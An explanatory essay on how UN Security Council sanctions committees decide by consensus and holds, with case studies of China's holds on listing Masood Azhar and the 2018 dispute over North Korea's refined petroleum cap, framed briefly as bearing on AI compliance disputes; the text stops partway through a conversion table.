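# Consensus and holds in UN Security Council sanctions committees, and what they imply for judging AI compliance

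## How a sanctions committee decides, and what a hold does

United Nations sanctions are measures short of armed force that the Security Council imposes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and that every member state must carry out. The Council has 15 members: five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. It first used sanctions in the 1960s, against South Africa and Southern Rhodesia. In 1990 it imposed comprehensive sanctions on Iraq. Since 2004 every new set has targeted particular people, organisations and goods, through asset freezes, travel bans, arms embargoes and bans on trade in commodities such as charcoal or diamonds.

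The Council sets out the measures in a resolution and usually has a sanctions committee administer them. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), published by the independent organisation Security Council Report, counts 30 of these committees created by 2019, of which 14 were then active. All 15 Council members sit on each committee. Each is named after the number of its founding resolution, as with the 1718 Committee (North Korea), the 1970 Committee (Libya) and the 1267 Committee (ISIL, the Islamic State group, and Al-Qaida). The committees decide without voting, and any one member can stop a decision. An AI agreement that left compliance disputes to the Council, or to a body built like one of its committees, could inherit this procedure.

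Much of what a committee decides is which people, companies and ships are on its sanctions list. Once it adds one (a "listing"), every state has to apply the freeze or the ban. Committees also take names off the list, grant exemptions (case-by-case permission for something the sanctions otherwise forbid) and send guidance to governments. They deal with alleged breaches too, but their mandates for this are loosely worded. The 1718 Committee is mandated to take "appropriate action" on information about alleged violations, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024), so its members can agree on a strong response, a weak one or none.

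The committee's annual report to the UN Security Council (2018) describes its routine work. The members listed 27 ships on 30 March 2018 and three more on 16 October, and in August they issued a notice on how to obtain exemptions for humanitarian deliveries. More recently, the Libya committee added another ship to its list on 24 November 2026, according to the UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026).

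The diplomats on most committees leave investigation to a panel of experts, a small group of outside specialists. The North Korea panel of 2018 had eight members, including specialists in missile technology, finance, customs and maritime transport. Panels visit the countries concerned, go through shipping papers, bank records and company registers, and interview officials. *Sanctions Committees*, a 2006 overview by Security Council Report, describes them as generally the investigative arm of the committee. A panel can name a company or a government in its report and recommend a listing, but only the committee or the Council can act on the recommendation.

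### Votes in the Council, consensus in a committee

The Council itself decides by vote. Under Article 27 of the Charter, any decision needs nine votes out of 15. A permanent member can veto a substantive decision by voting against it, but an abstention is not a veto. Permanent members have no veto over procedural decisions, such as setting the agenda or inviting someone to speak. One permanent member can therefore block a substantive resolution by voting against it, and any seven members can block one by declining to support it.

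Both halves of the rule applied on 17 September 2026, when the United States proposed renewing the panel of experts on Iran. Russia objected to the agenda, but vetoes do not apply to the agenda, so the meeting went ahead. The draft then won 11 votes, with two abstentions, but failed because Russia and China voted against it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). A panel exists only as long as the Council keeps renewing it, and the vote ended independent monitoring of the Iran sanctions (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Ten weeks later, the Council unanimously extended the panel on the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab to the end of 2027 (Xinhua, 2026, *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee*).

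In a committee, 11 supporters out of 15 would not have been enough either, but for a different reason. Committees decide by consensus, which here means that a proposal passes if no member objects, even if some members never actively approve it. Security Council Report wrote that in a committee "all 15 members have vetoes". That uses the word loosely, since the Charter gives the veto to only five states, but any committee member can block a proposal. Latvia or Bahrain, both elected members in 2026, can stop a listing alone, though neither could stop a resolution that way.

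A member also does not have to recuse itself when a proposal concerns it or a friendly state. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but that rule covers the peaceful settlement of disputes under Chapter VI, not sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII. Even under Chapter VI the rule has nearly fallen out of use, and Security Council Report dates the last such abstention to June 1960. The 1267 Committee's rules on decisions contain no similar requirement.

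Consensus is a settled practice of the Council's subsidiary bodies, but the Council can choose another arrangement. It did so in January 2016, when the nuclear deal with Iran took effect and a lighter arrangement replaced the old Iran sanctions committee. Sievers and Daws (2016) explain in *Security Council establishes a mechanism for tasks related to the Iran JCPOA* that members would normally seek consensus, but the Council expressly kept the possibility of a vote. The Council also reversed the default for certain nuclear-related purchases. The Joint Commission, a body set up under the deal, would recommend for or against each purchase, and its recommendation took effect after five working days unless the Council had adopted a resolution to reject it. Such a resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so a single objecting member could ask for a vote but could not block the purchase.

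### The written procedure

Committees mostly decide on paper. The steps are set out most usefully in the ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), which the 1267 Committee last amended, as far as its published record goes, on 10 March 2023. (They cite a Council resolution of 2021. The Council has since moved on to resolution 2734 of 2024, which a UN Security Council (2026) press release from September cites as the basis of the sanctions.)

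The chair sends the proposal to all members and asks for objections by a deadline. Members generally get five full working days, or ten for a request to list or delist a name. The chair can shorten the period in an emergency. If no member objects by the deadline, the proposal passes. Diplomats call this the no-objection procedure.

A member that does not want the proposal to pass can object or place a hold. An objection is a formal refusal, and one is enough to block the proposal. A hold is a request for more time, and the member must give a reason for it. Oddly, the guidelines' sections on decisions and listing don't require a reason for objecting to a new name, though the section on delisting does require one for objecting to a removal.

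A matter under a hold is "pending". The Secretariat, the UN staff who serve the committee, adds it to a list circulated to members every month, and the proposing state learns that a member has placed a hold. While the matter is pending, any other member can add a hold, even if it raised no difficulty before the first deadline. A holding member can ask the committee to get more information from the states concerned. After three months it must give the committee an update on its progress, which the committee passes on to the proposing state. The matter stays pending until one holding member turns its hold into an objection or all of them withdraw their holds.

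Unless a resolution sets a different period, a proposal on hold counts as approved if it is still pending six months after the original deadline. Before then, a member with a hold can ask for up to three more months on the ground of "extraordinary circumstances". That request also goes through the no-objection procedure, so any other member can refuse it. If the extra time runs out without an objection to the proposal, the proposal is approved.

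A hold also ends when the member that placed it leaves the Council. New members are told about all pending matters a month before they join, so that one of them can take over the hold if it wants to. This rule applies only to holds placed by the ten elected members, because the permanent members never leave.

The North Korea committee's rules are similar but slightly less strict. According to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018), members have five working days, or fewer in urgent cases, "but usually no less than two". A hold should "normally" last no more than six months, with up to three more in extraordinary circumstances. The word "normally" allows exceptions that the 1267 text does not. Each committee writes its own guidelines, and under the current compendium of the Council's working methods, the UN Security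 Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), those guidelines govern whatever the compendium does not cover.

Attempts to make the committees' procedures more consistent have been modest. In 2016 the ten elected members, who then chaired the sanctions committees, agreed on which papers the Secretariat could circulate on its own (such as lists of holds and expert reports) and which had to go through the chair (requests for listings and exemptions, and allegations of non-compliance). Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Administrative delineation of correspondence agreed by ten sanctions committee Chairs*, call this cooperation unprecedented and note that it came amid growing frustration that larger reform efforts had achieved little.

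That division of papers matters because the no-objection period starts only when someone circulates the proposal. In May 2026, a report on the work of the 1737 Committee, the Iran committee whose existence Russia and China dispute, was due to be circulated under a no-objection procedure. China held the Council presidency and was standing in for the missing chair, so it could delay the report without placing a hold. It preferred not to send the report, and Colombia did so when its own presidency began in June, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

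### Nine months, then no

Suppose state A asks the 1267 Committee to list a company, and state B, a committee member, does not want the company listed. The dates below are invented, but the intervals follow the guidelines.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 April 2027 | The chair circulates A's request. Members have ten full working days. |
| 16 April | B places a hold and gives its reason. |
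| 19 April | The ten days end without an objection. The matter is pending and the six-month limit starts to run. |
| 16 July | B owes the committee an update. |
| 1 October | B asks for three more months, citing extraordinary circumstances. Nobody objects within the five working days. |
| 19 October | The six months end. Without the extension, the company would now go on the list. |
| 18 January 2028 | B objects, and the proposal fails in the committee. |
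| 19 January 2028 | The last day of the extension. Had B stayed silent, the company would have gone on the list by the end of the next working day. |

A receives a refusal nine months and 13 days after the request was circulated, though B could have refused in the first two weeks. B gave a reason, an update and a claim of extraordinary circumstances during that time, and the procedure didn't require anyone to judge whether they were adequate. Another member could have refused the extension in October, but B would then have objected that month.

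The time limits seem to work only on a member that is unwilling to refuse openly. They push such a member to do so or give way. This has some value, because until the limit expires, a hold lets a government block a listing while saying it is still studying the file. Nothing in the decision rules prevents A from proposing the same company again, which would restart the time limit for both sides.

An elected member's hold ends when the member leaves the Council. If B's term ended on 31 December 2027, its hold would lapse that day, with the extension still running, and the listing would presumably go through if nobody else had placed a hold. To keep blocking it, B would have to object before it left or find another member to continue the hold.

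After an objection, the chair is supposed to consult further. If there is still no consensus, the member concerned can take the matter to the Security Council, where the ordinary voting rule applies. If B is one of the ten elected members, nine votes can list the company over its objection, but if B is one of the five permanent members, it can veto the resolution. Security Council Report describes such referrals as rare.

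Perhaps more often, the Council decides the question itself. According to figures in Security Council Report's fact sheet, Council resolutions accounted for all 40 individuals and 12 entities added to the North Korea list in 2017. The committee itself designated only eight ships that year. A resolution is quicker when the permanent members have already reached a deal.

### How a panel's report becomes public

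A panel's findings pass through the same committee. The Council resolution that creates or renews the panel sets what it must report on and when, typically an interim report partway through the mandate and a final report near its end. The panel writes the text and submits it to the committee with a covering letter. The letter in the UN Security Council's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025), from the group of experts that serves the 1267 Committee, is typical. In it, the coordinator says the team took in information up to 22 June 2025 and offers to discuss the report with the members.

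The Secretariat then circulates the report, and the committee discusses it, normally in a closed meeting. The chair sends it to the President of the Security Council, and it is published as a numbered Council document. In 2026 no chairs were in place, so the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) is addressed to the Council President from the Council President, acting for the absent chair of the 1267 Committee.

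Panel reports are usually published, but committee members can object. In 2006 Security Council Report wrote that a member might "in theory" do so, and disputes over publication did arise over a North Korea report in 2018 and a Libya report in 2020. A published report contains the panel's own findings, and the committee does not adopt them by allowing publication. If the panel recommends listing a ship, the listing still has to get past all 15 members.

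The members also help decide who writes the reports. A senior UN official proposes candidates from a roster, and the Secretary-General appoints them only after the committee has agreed to each one by consensus.

### For and against consensus

One argument for consensus is that it makes members more equal. Elected members do most of the work of chairing the committees, but in the Council they can do little against a permanent member that has made up its mind. In a committee, any of the 15 members can block a decision, so permanent members have to bargain with elected ones. This helps elected members, but their power to block is still weaker than a permanent member's. As the timeline shows, an elected member's hold expires with its term, and a referral to the Council can override its objection but not a permanent member's.

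Compliance is the stronger argument for consensus. Sanctions take effect only when national customs officers, port authorities and banks apply them, and a government that rejects a decision may well not enforce it. In 2025, for example, France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal to restore the old UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China hold that the move was invalid and that the sanctions have lapsed for good. They do not consider themselves bound, and they do not recognise the committee. Sanctions that two permanent members ignore are much weaker than sanctions they have accepted, however good the legal case. But this dispute concerns a whole set of sanctions, and it is less clear that a major power would reject a sanctions system because the others had outvoted it on one shipping company. Agreement in the Council does not guarantee that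 states will act, either. The Council adopted resolution 2397 on North Korea unanimously in December 2017, but a year later the committee had received only 66 reports on how states were implementing it, from a UN membership of 193.

Requiring consensus also offers some protection against error. A listing can freeze everything a person owns without a trial. Under the 1267 guidelines a criminal charge or conviction is not required, the evidence may consist of intelligence, and the proposing state can keep parts of its case confidential. An objection from a sceptical government is one of the few checks before the freeze begins. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures for People, Entities to Get Off Sanctions* quotes Dmitry Polyansky, a Russian envoy to the UN, as saying that sanctions "need to be irreproachable, be substantiated". That principle is sound, even though Russia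 also uses it for its own ends. But consensus only gives members the power to stop a listing, without providing a way to examine the evidence for it. A member can block a strong case with the same message it would use to block a weak one, and because the committees meet in closed session, outsiders may have trouble telling whether the blocked case was strong or weak.

The main objection to the rule is that it protects the well-connected as well as the innocent, because members need not give reasons for an objection or abstain when they have an interest in the case. The resulting delay does little harm to the member that causes it, but it burdens the proposing state and the panel, which may have spent a year on the evidence.

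Appointing committee chairs also requires every Council member's agreement. Members treat the yearly distribution of chairs as a single package, so a dispute over one post can leave all of them empty. For 2026, the United States at first opposed Colombia's wish to chair the Haiti committee, and Colombia gave way in December 2025. Russia and China then refused to accept a package that included the Iran committee, while the Western permanent members insisted on including it. The deadlock had lasted a record eight months by 19 August 2026, when the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 issued a joint protest (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

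The committees still did some work. Council presidents, who change every month, processed exemption and listing requests and chaired seven discussions of expert reports between March and June. But Security Council Report found that the presidents did only the urgent part of a chair's job. Committees received no briefings from UN agencies and did not hear from their own experts between reports. Some of this was tactical rather than a result of workload, as some members apparently thought that carrying on as usual would reduce the pressure to settle the dispute.

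Security Council Report lists several possible solutions. Continuing members could keep their chairs from one year to the next, leaving only vacated posts to negotiate. A continuing vice-chair could take over automatically on 1 January. Or the Council could assign the posts by alphabetical order, regional rotation or lot. All of these would replace a decision that needs everyone's agreement with one that takes effect unless somebody changes it. Members would probably object to the last option because they want some choice and might end up chairing a committee that doesn't interest them or that they lack the staff to run.

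## China's holds on listing Masood Azhar, 2009 to 2019

Masood Azhar is a Pakistani militant whom India released from prison in 1999 in exchange for hostages on a hijacked airliner. He then founded Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group that fights Indian rule in Kashmir. The 1267 Committee listed the group in October 2001 for its links to Al-Qaida, but it did not list Azhar until 1 May 2019. In the decade before that, governments asked the committee four times to list him, and China placed a hold each time. Neither India nor Pakistan had a seat on the Council at the time of any of these requests. India could still propose a name without one, but Pakistan needed a committee member to block the listing on its behalf.

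### Four requests

India made the first request alone. It named Azhar along with Abdul Rehman Makki and Azam Cheema, two members of Lashkar-e-Taiba, another Pakistan-based group. China placed a hold on all three on 28 April 2009. The United States asked China to lift the hold, and in August a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, Shen Yinyin, told an American diplomat that India had not supplied enough information. Shen said China had asked India for more, and India had reportedly answered that its file was sufficient. Shen was also annoyed by press reports that India had given Britain extra material when Britain asked. A leaked embassy cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, records the conversation. Shen's explanation is the most specific one China is known to have given in ten years, and it is fairly credible, since Britain had apparently wanted more information from India too.

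India tried again in early 2016, after an attack on its air base at Pathankot. This time it had American, British and French support, according to The Pioneer's *UN tags Pak-based JeM chief as ultra after China relents*. China placed a hold around the end of March. Its UN ambassador said that "any listing would have to meet the requirements", as quoted in Rediff's *For China, Azhar doesn't 'qualify' to be a terrorist* (2016). In October China extended the hold because there were "still different views" on the request, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. On 30 December it blocked the request for good, and India had to start again, according to Business Standard's *China blocks proposal to list Azhar as designated terrorist*.

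If the time limits worked then as they do now, China must have objected to the request, because a proposal that outlasts its holds is approved. Some Indian officials said instead that the request had lapsed after two holds. China was the only one of the 15 members to object, according to domain-b's *US moves UN to get JeM chief Masood Azhar declared global terrorist*, but Pakistan presented the outcome as the whole committee's judgment. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *In response to queries regarding media reports* (2017) said that the committee had "rejected a politically motivated proposal".

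The United States made the third request in January 2017, again with British and French backing. China placed a hold just before the ten-day deadline, extended it in August and blocked the request when the extension ran out on 2 November. In February a Chinese spokesperson said that "solid evidence" was needed, according to Eastern Mirror's *China* (2017). By October, Dawn (2017) reported, the Foreign Ministry wanted cast-iron evidence and the full backing of the committee's members, and it regretted that the committee had not reached consensus. This last reason is circular, because any member's refusal prevents consensus, so a member that cites the lack of consensus may only be citing its own refusal. The Wire pointed out that two months before it blocked the request, China had signed a declaration of the BRICS states (a group that includes India and Russia) that named Jaish-e-Mohammed among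 the groups causing violence in the region.

The fourth request followed a much deadlier attack, a suicide bombing that killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, on 14 February 2019. Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility, and India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory later that month. The United States, Britain and France submitted the request on 27 February. China placed a hold on it on 13 March, an hour before the deadline, The Wire (2019) reported. China gave no reason in its note to the committee, which Reuters saw, according to The Daily Star's *China again blocks UN move*. The committee's current guidelines require a member to give a reason when it places a hold.

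China explained the hold to journalists the next day. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lu Kang's Regular Press Conference on March 14, 2019* (2019), records the spokesman asking for more time and for "a solution agreed by all". He hoped the committee's actions would help the countries concerned settle their issues through dialogue, and said the hold would ease regional tension. He did not identify any gap in the evidence. Worry about a war between two nuclear powers is a respectable reason for delay, but it has no bearing on whether Azhar was associated with Al-Qaida.

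The Express Tribune reported that another spokesman said a hold was "completely different from a veto in the Security Council". He was legally right, but the difference was small for the proposers, because two earlier Chinese holds had each lasted nine months and ended in an objection, and China could veto any attempt to overrule it in the Council.

### The threat of an open vote

On 27 March 2019 the United States, with British and French support, circulated a draft resolution in the Security Council that would have listed Azhar directly. The Wire, citing UN sources, reported that the three states had never tried this before with Azhar.

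China could have defeated the draft only by voting against it in public. According to domain-b's *UNSC lists Masood Azhar as global terrorist after China lifts hold*, China wanted to avoid explaining its position publicly and preferred the committee, whose proceedings are private. The draft also condemned the "heinous and cowardly suicide bombing" at Pulwama (Lakshman 2019, *U.S. Circulates Draft Resolution On Azhar In Security Council*), so a veto would have looked like a refusal to condemn the attack.

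China replied that the United States had set a "bad precedent". Its spokesman said that most Council members wanted to settle the matter in the committee and that China had already been making progress there (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on April 1, 2019*, 2019). Pakistan objected that action outside the committee would "undermine the integrity of the sanctions regime", according to VOA's *Pakistan, China Slam Fresh US Anti-Terror Move in UN* (2019). This objection was legally weak because the committee is a subsidiary body of the Council, which can list people itself.

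The three states never put the draft to a vote. After more negotiation, they sent the committee a revised request on 28 April, according to Arab News' *UN blacklists founder of Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed* (2019), though The Hindu dated the start of the no-objection period to 23 April. Nobody objected, and the committee listed Azhar on 1 May. Whichever date is right, the committee approved the revised request in less than the ten working days that passed before China placed its hold on the February request.

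It is hard to tell how much the threat of a vote contributed. Analysts quoted in Zheng's *Why China dropped its opposition to UN blacklisting of Pakistan-based terror chief* pointed to China's fear of isolation, and some also thought the new wording made the change possible because it avoided angering Pakistan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *India's Completed Quest to Put Masood Azhar on the Global Terrorist List* (2019) describes a possible trade in which India toned down its criticism of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. According to The Quint, India's spokesman said his government did not negotiate on national security.

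The threat probably made delay more damaging for China, and the new wording gave it something to offer Pakistan. But the threat alone does not seem to have been enough. China had said it would oppose the draft because it bypassed the committee, and it accepted the listing only after the proposers returned to the committee with a revised text.

### What the committee published

When the committee lists someone, it publishes a short summary of its reasons. The UN Security Council's *Mohammed Masood Azhar Alvi* (2019) bases the listing on his association with Al-Qaida through Jaish-e-Mohammed, which he founded and has financed since. It recounts his release in exchange for 155 hostages and his earlier leadership of another listed group, Harakat ul-Mujahidin. It also mentions recruitment posters from 2008 in which he called for volunteers to fight Western forces in Afghanistan.

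The listing does not mention Pulwama or Kashmir, or describe any attack by Jaish-e-Mohammed, though India blames the group for assaults on its parliament in 2001 and on Pathankot in 2016. The Hindu obtained a copy of the February request, which stated that the group had "claimed responsibility for a suicide attack in Pulwama". According to Arab News, the United States, Britain and France removed this reference to win China's support. Dawn (2019) reported that they also dropped references to the Kashmiri uprising and to Pakistani institutions.

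Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Listing of Maulana Masood Azhar* (2019) that the committee approved the listing once the proposers had removed "politically motivated attempts" to link it with Pulwama and the Kashmiri struggle. Indian officials replied that the designation had never been based on a single incident. India's UN ambassador called Pulwama "a settled issue" because the Council had already condemned the bombing in a statement on 21 February.

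The shorter text had some merit. The 1267 list is for people and groups associated with Al-Qaida or ISIL, and an attack on Indian police in Kashmir does not prove such an association. The committee had already accepted the link between Jaish-e-Mohammed and Al-Qaida in 2001, so it needed only to connect Azhar to Jaish-e-Mohammed, and nobody seriously disputed that connection. Despite the cuts, Azhar got the same asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo that he would have got under the February request. Pakistan, whose enforcement mattered most, said that it would enforce the sanctions "forthwith", which it might not have said about a text that blamed it for Pulwama.

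But diplomats and analysts had long called such listings largely symbolic, The Wire (2019) reported, because other listed militants lived in Pakistan with little trouble. If so, what the committee put on record was a large part of the dispute. The summary includes Azhar's recruitment of fighters for Afghanistan but omits what his group did in India. To get a finding against him in 2019, the proposers had to leave out the events that had prompted their request.

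The dates in the summary also count against China's stated reasons. Apart from the listing itself, everything it describes dates from 2008 or earlier, before the hold of April 2009. India may not have set out these facts properly in its first request, and members may have seen confidential evidence that the summary omits. Still, China said it dropped its objection after studying "revised materials", and the only publicly known revisions were deletions.

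### Holds by other states

By December 2009, American officials had concluded that China placed some of these holds as favours to Pakistan. In a cable that month, reproduced in Defence IQ's *WikiLeaks 'Cablegate'*, the State Department wrote that Pakistan sought to block listings "by requesting that China place holds on the nominations". According to another cable, in Jewish Virtual Library's *Leaked Cables on Saudi Arabia*, China had earlier held up the listing of Hafiz Saeed, the leader of Lashkar-e-Taiba, "at the behest of Pakistan". The committee listed him only in December 2008, after the group's attacks in Mumbai. The United States wanted these listings, but it wrote the cables for its own diplomats and had little reason to mislead them. In China's favour, the December 2009 cable also records that China had let through an American nomination connected with Pakistan that June.

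Elected members have also placed holds. The same cable describes an American request to list the Revival of Islamic Heritage Society, a Kuwaiti charity. Indonesia placed a hold because the charity operated there. Libya placed another, citing insufficient information, though the State Department thought it did so "probably at Kuwait's behest". Indonesia's hold ended when it left the Council, and Libya's was due to lapse in 2010 unless a new member took it over. A permanent member never has to leave the Council, so it can use holds to protect its friends for longer.

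After Azhar's listing, China kept placing holds on proposals to list Pakistan-based militants. In 2022 it stopped India and the United States from listing Azhar's younger brother, Abdul Rauf Azhar, though the other 14 members supported the proposal, according to Mangalam. In June 2022 it also placed a hold on listing Makki, one of the three men in India's 2009 request. It later dropped that hold, and the committee listed Makki on 16 January 2023, nearly 14 years after India first asked.

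China's 2009 hold on listing Masood Azhar may have been at least partly about evidence. Weak evidence and a request from an ally can both be reasons for the same hold, and the weak evidence makes a good public explanation for granting the request. From 2016 on, protecting Pakistan explains China's conduct better. China kept changing its stated standard for listing him, and the hold ended after negotiations over wording that Pakistan disliked.

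The roles reversed in 2025 over the Balochistan Liberation Army (BLA), a separatist group that attacks Pakistani forces and Chinese interests in Pakistan. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, joined China in asking the committee to list the BLA and its suicide squad, the Majeed Brigade. The United States, Britain and France reportedly placed a hold that September.

In June 2026 Indian outlets reported that the request had failed. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *पाकिस्तान-चीन को UN में बड़ा झटका* (2026), the United States had stopped it for lack of evidence that the two groups had direct links to Al-Qaida or ISIL. It is unclear whether this was a new hold or an objection. But a hold placed in September 2025 would have reached its nine-month limit at about that time, forcing the holding states to object or give way.

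The United States does not dispute that the BLA is a terrorist group, and put it on its own terrorism list in July 2019, as a Pakistani state news agency pointed out in The Express Tribune's *UNSC blacklisting of BLA key to sustained regional security, counterterrorism cooperation* (2026). It reportedly objects that the group does not fit the committee's list. That is a better argument than any China made about Azhar after 2009, because the committee had never found that the BLA was linked to Al-Qaida or ISIL. The objection also serves the US government's interest in good relations with India.

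New evidence has since weakened the argument somewhat. In August 2026 a UN report found that the BLA shared illicit logistical networks with ISIL-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, according to The Express Tribune's *UN report flags BLA’s tactical collaboration with Afghan-based groups* (2026). Sharing smuggling routes may be a business arrangement rather than association, but it is at least the kind of link the United States had reportedly found lacking.

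In November, China again asked for sanctions on the Balochistan Liberation Army (BLA) and its Majeed Brigade. Its ambassador, Sun Lei, urged members to set aside "political considerations" and build consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *China renews UNSC push to sanction BLA, Majeed Brigade* (2026). In 2022, a diplomat had used the same phrase to complain about China's hold on listing Azhar's brother.

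## The 2018 dispute over North Korea's refined petroleum cap

In July 2018 the United States asked the 1718 Committee to declare that North Korea had imported more refined petroleum than the Security Council allowed, and to halt all further deliveries that year. Russia placed a hold on the request, and China supported the hold. Groups of 26 states in 2019 and 43 in 2020 made similar requests. Russia and China opposed those too, and the committee did not make the declaration.

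### What the resolution requires

The UN Security Council set the cap on 22 December 2017, after North Korea launched a ballistic missile in November. Paragraph 5 of *Resolution 2397 (2017)* bans supplying North Korea with refined petroleum products, such as diesel and kerosene, except for up to 500,000 barrels in each calendar year from 2018. The exception applies only if the supplying state reports its deliveries to the committee every 30 days, nobody linked to North Korea's weapons programmes or to sanctions evasion takes part, and the fuel is for the livelihood of North Koreans.

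The committee publishes the totals on its website, by month and by supplying country. Its Secretary, a member of the UN staff, must notify all member states when the year's deliveries reach 75 per cent of the cap, and again at 90 and 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, or 475,000 barrels, the Secretary must also tell states to stop deliveries immediately for the rest of the year.

Formally, the Secretary does not need the committee's permission to send these notices. If every supplier reports its sales, the Secretary only has to add them up. But paragraph 5 does not give anyone the task of deciding whether a smuggled cargo arrived and how large it was. The United States took that question to the committee, where a single member could block a decision.

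### Counting tankers

The United States sent the committee a confidential report on 12 July 2018. The United States had counted at least 89 tanker calls at North Korean ports between 1 January and 30 May, and believed the tankers were delivering fuel taken from other ships at sea. The Council had banned such ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean vessels in 2017, and the ships involved often switch off their tracking signals. The United States asked the committee to tell all member states and the public about the breach and to order an immediate halt to deliveries. The Netherlands, which chaired the committee, set a deadline of noon on 19 July for objections, according to Newsweek Pakistan's *Confidential U.S. report accuses Pyongyang of violating sanctions with illegal oil imports*.

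American officials could count the ships but could not measure their cargoes. They took each tanker's deadweight tonnage (the total weight the ship can carry), assumed how full the ship was, and converted the result at about 7.7 barrels per ton. The UN Security Council published the list of port calls in March 2019, as an annex to the final report of the panel of experts on North Korea. It has three estimates:

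| Assumed load | Tons | Barrels |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 65,783 | 506,529 |
| Half | 98,675 | 759,793 |
| 90 per cent, which the United States called "fully loaded" | 177,614 | 1,367,628 |

The highest estimate is 2.7 times the cap, while the lowest exceeds it by only 6,529 barrels. If the tankers had been less than 32.9 per cent full on average, these deliveries alone would not have broken the cap.

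The number of deliveries was also an assumption, because a tanker may call at a port to move fuel along the coast rather than to import it. In April 2018, the list shows the *Sam Ma 2* calling at Chongjin, Hamhung and then Chongjin again, which could be coastal trade or smuggling. But if the tankers were half full, about 31 of the 89 calls would have to be something other than imports for the total to fall below the cap. If they were 90 per cent full, about 57 would. These totals also leave out the fuel that Russia and China openly sold to North Korea, which counts towards the same 500,000 barrels.

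### Russia's hold

Russia placed its hold on the day of the deadline. Its mission told the committee it was "seeking additional information on every single case" of alleged illegal transfer, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and Russia delay US bid to halt refined petroleum exports*. China asked the United States for more facts so that all states could study the matter and judge it. Russia also had a direct interest in the case, but no rule required it to step aside. According to the American report, a Russian-flagged tanker, the *Patriot*, passed fuel on 10 April to a ship that reached the North Korean port of Nampo five days later.

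Diplomats said the hold was for six months, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Russia, China urge delay as US seeks to cut off oil* (2018). That was the normal limit in this committee, but because the hold was placed in July, it ran until January 2019. The duty to stop deliveries lasts only until the end of the calendar year, and North Korea gets a new allowance on 1 January. So an ordinary hold was enough, without an objection, to defeat the request for a halt. The committee could still have declared afterwards that North Korea had broken the 2018 cap, but there would have been no 2018 deliveries left to stop.

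The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, rejected the request for more information the next day. In remarks reproduced by Katzeff Silberstein, she said that the committee had what it needed and asked whether Russia and China wanted to keep supplying the oil. On 30 July Russia made a second argument, writing to the panel of experts that there were no grounds for suspending deliveries because the reported figures did not officially reach the cap.

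In September the United States reported 59 more deliveries, for a total of 148 by 18 August, and provided satellite images of tankers unloading at Nampo. It wrote that if the tankers were full, North Korea had imported almost six times its allowance. Compared with the July estimate, this implies that the later deliveries averaged roughly 25,000 barrels each, up from about 15,000 in the first five months, so either the tankers had become larger or the United States had changed how it estimated their loads.

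Russia answered on 21 September that this "fragmentary information" and computer modelling were not enough to justify a halt. It called for a full investigation by the panel, although its ambassador had confirmed three weeks earlier that a panel report repeating the finding was on hold, according to RFE/RL.

The panel's final report gave Russia some support. The experts wrote that they lacked "the definitive evidence to conclude that the cap has been breached". This is hard to reconcile with their summary, in which they accused North Korea of "flouting the caps" on petroleum.

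The panel documented one very large transfer. On 28 October 2018 a tanker called the *Yuk Tung*, which the committee had put on its sanctions list in March, took on 57,623 barrels of refined petroleum in the East China Sea, more than a tenth of North Korea's yearly allowance. Its crew had painted a false name on it and were broadcasting the identity number of its sister ship, which had been anchored off West Africa when the deception began. The disguise fooled a leading Singapore oil trader, the banks that handled the payment and a British insurer. The panel needed tracking data, papers from a scrapyard in Bangladesh, a false registration certificate and the traders' own documents to establish this. Russia was asking for information on every one of dozens of transfers.

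### Tons and barrels

The committee had trouble counting even the legal trade. Russia and China, the only countries that reported selling refined petroleum to North Korea (Malay Mail, 2020), gave their figures in tons, but the cap is in barrels. A ton is a weight and a barrel is a volume, so the conversion depends on the fuel's density. The same resolution capped crude oil at 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons, but it gave no equivalent in tons for refined products, and the committee's members could not agree on one.

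In its final reports of 2019 and 2020, the panel asked the committee to choose a rate for converting tons to barrels. The 2020 report lists rates from 6.4 barrels per ton for residual fuel oil to 8.4 for gasoline, with an industry average of 8.0 for a mixture of products. Even within the panel, "a couple of experts" rejected the basis for these calculations.

Reported sales came closest to the cap in 2019, so that year is the best test of how much the conversion rate mattered. Russia and China together reported 56,206.92 tons, according to Talmon and Dickmann-Peña (2020), in *Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council*. The table converts that figure at several rates, the highest of which comes from the UN Statistics Division's *2022 United Nations Energy Statistics Yearbook*.

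| Barrels per ton | Basis | Barrels in 2019 | Share of cap | Last notice due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Residual fuel oil | 359,700 | 71.9% | None |
| 7.62 | The resolution's figures for crude oil | 428,200 | 85.6% | 75% |
| 8.0 | Industry average for mixed products | 449,700 | 89.9% | 75% |
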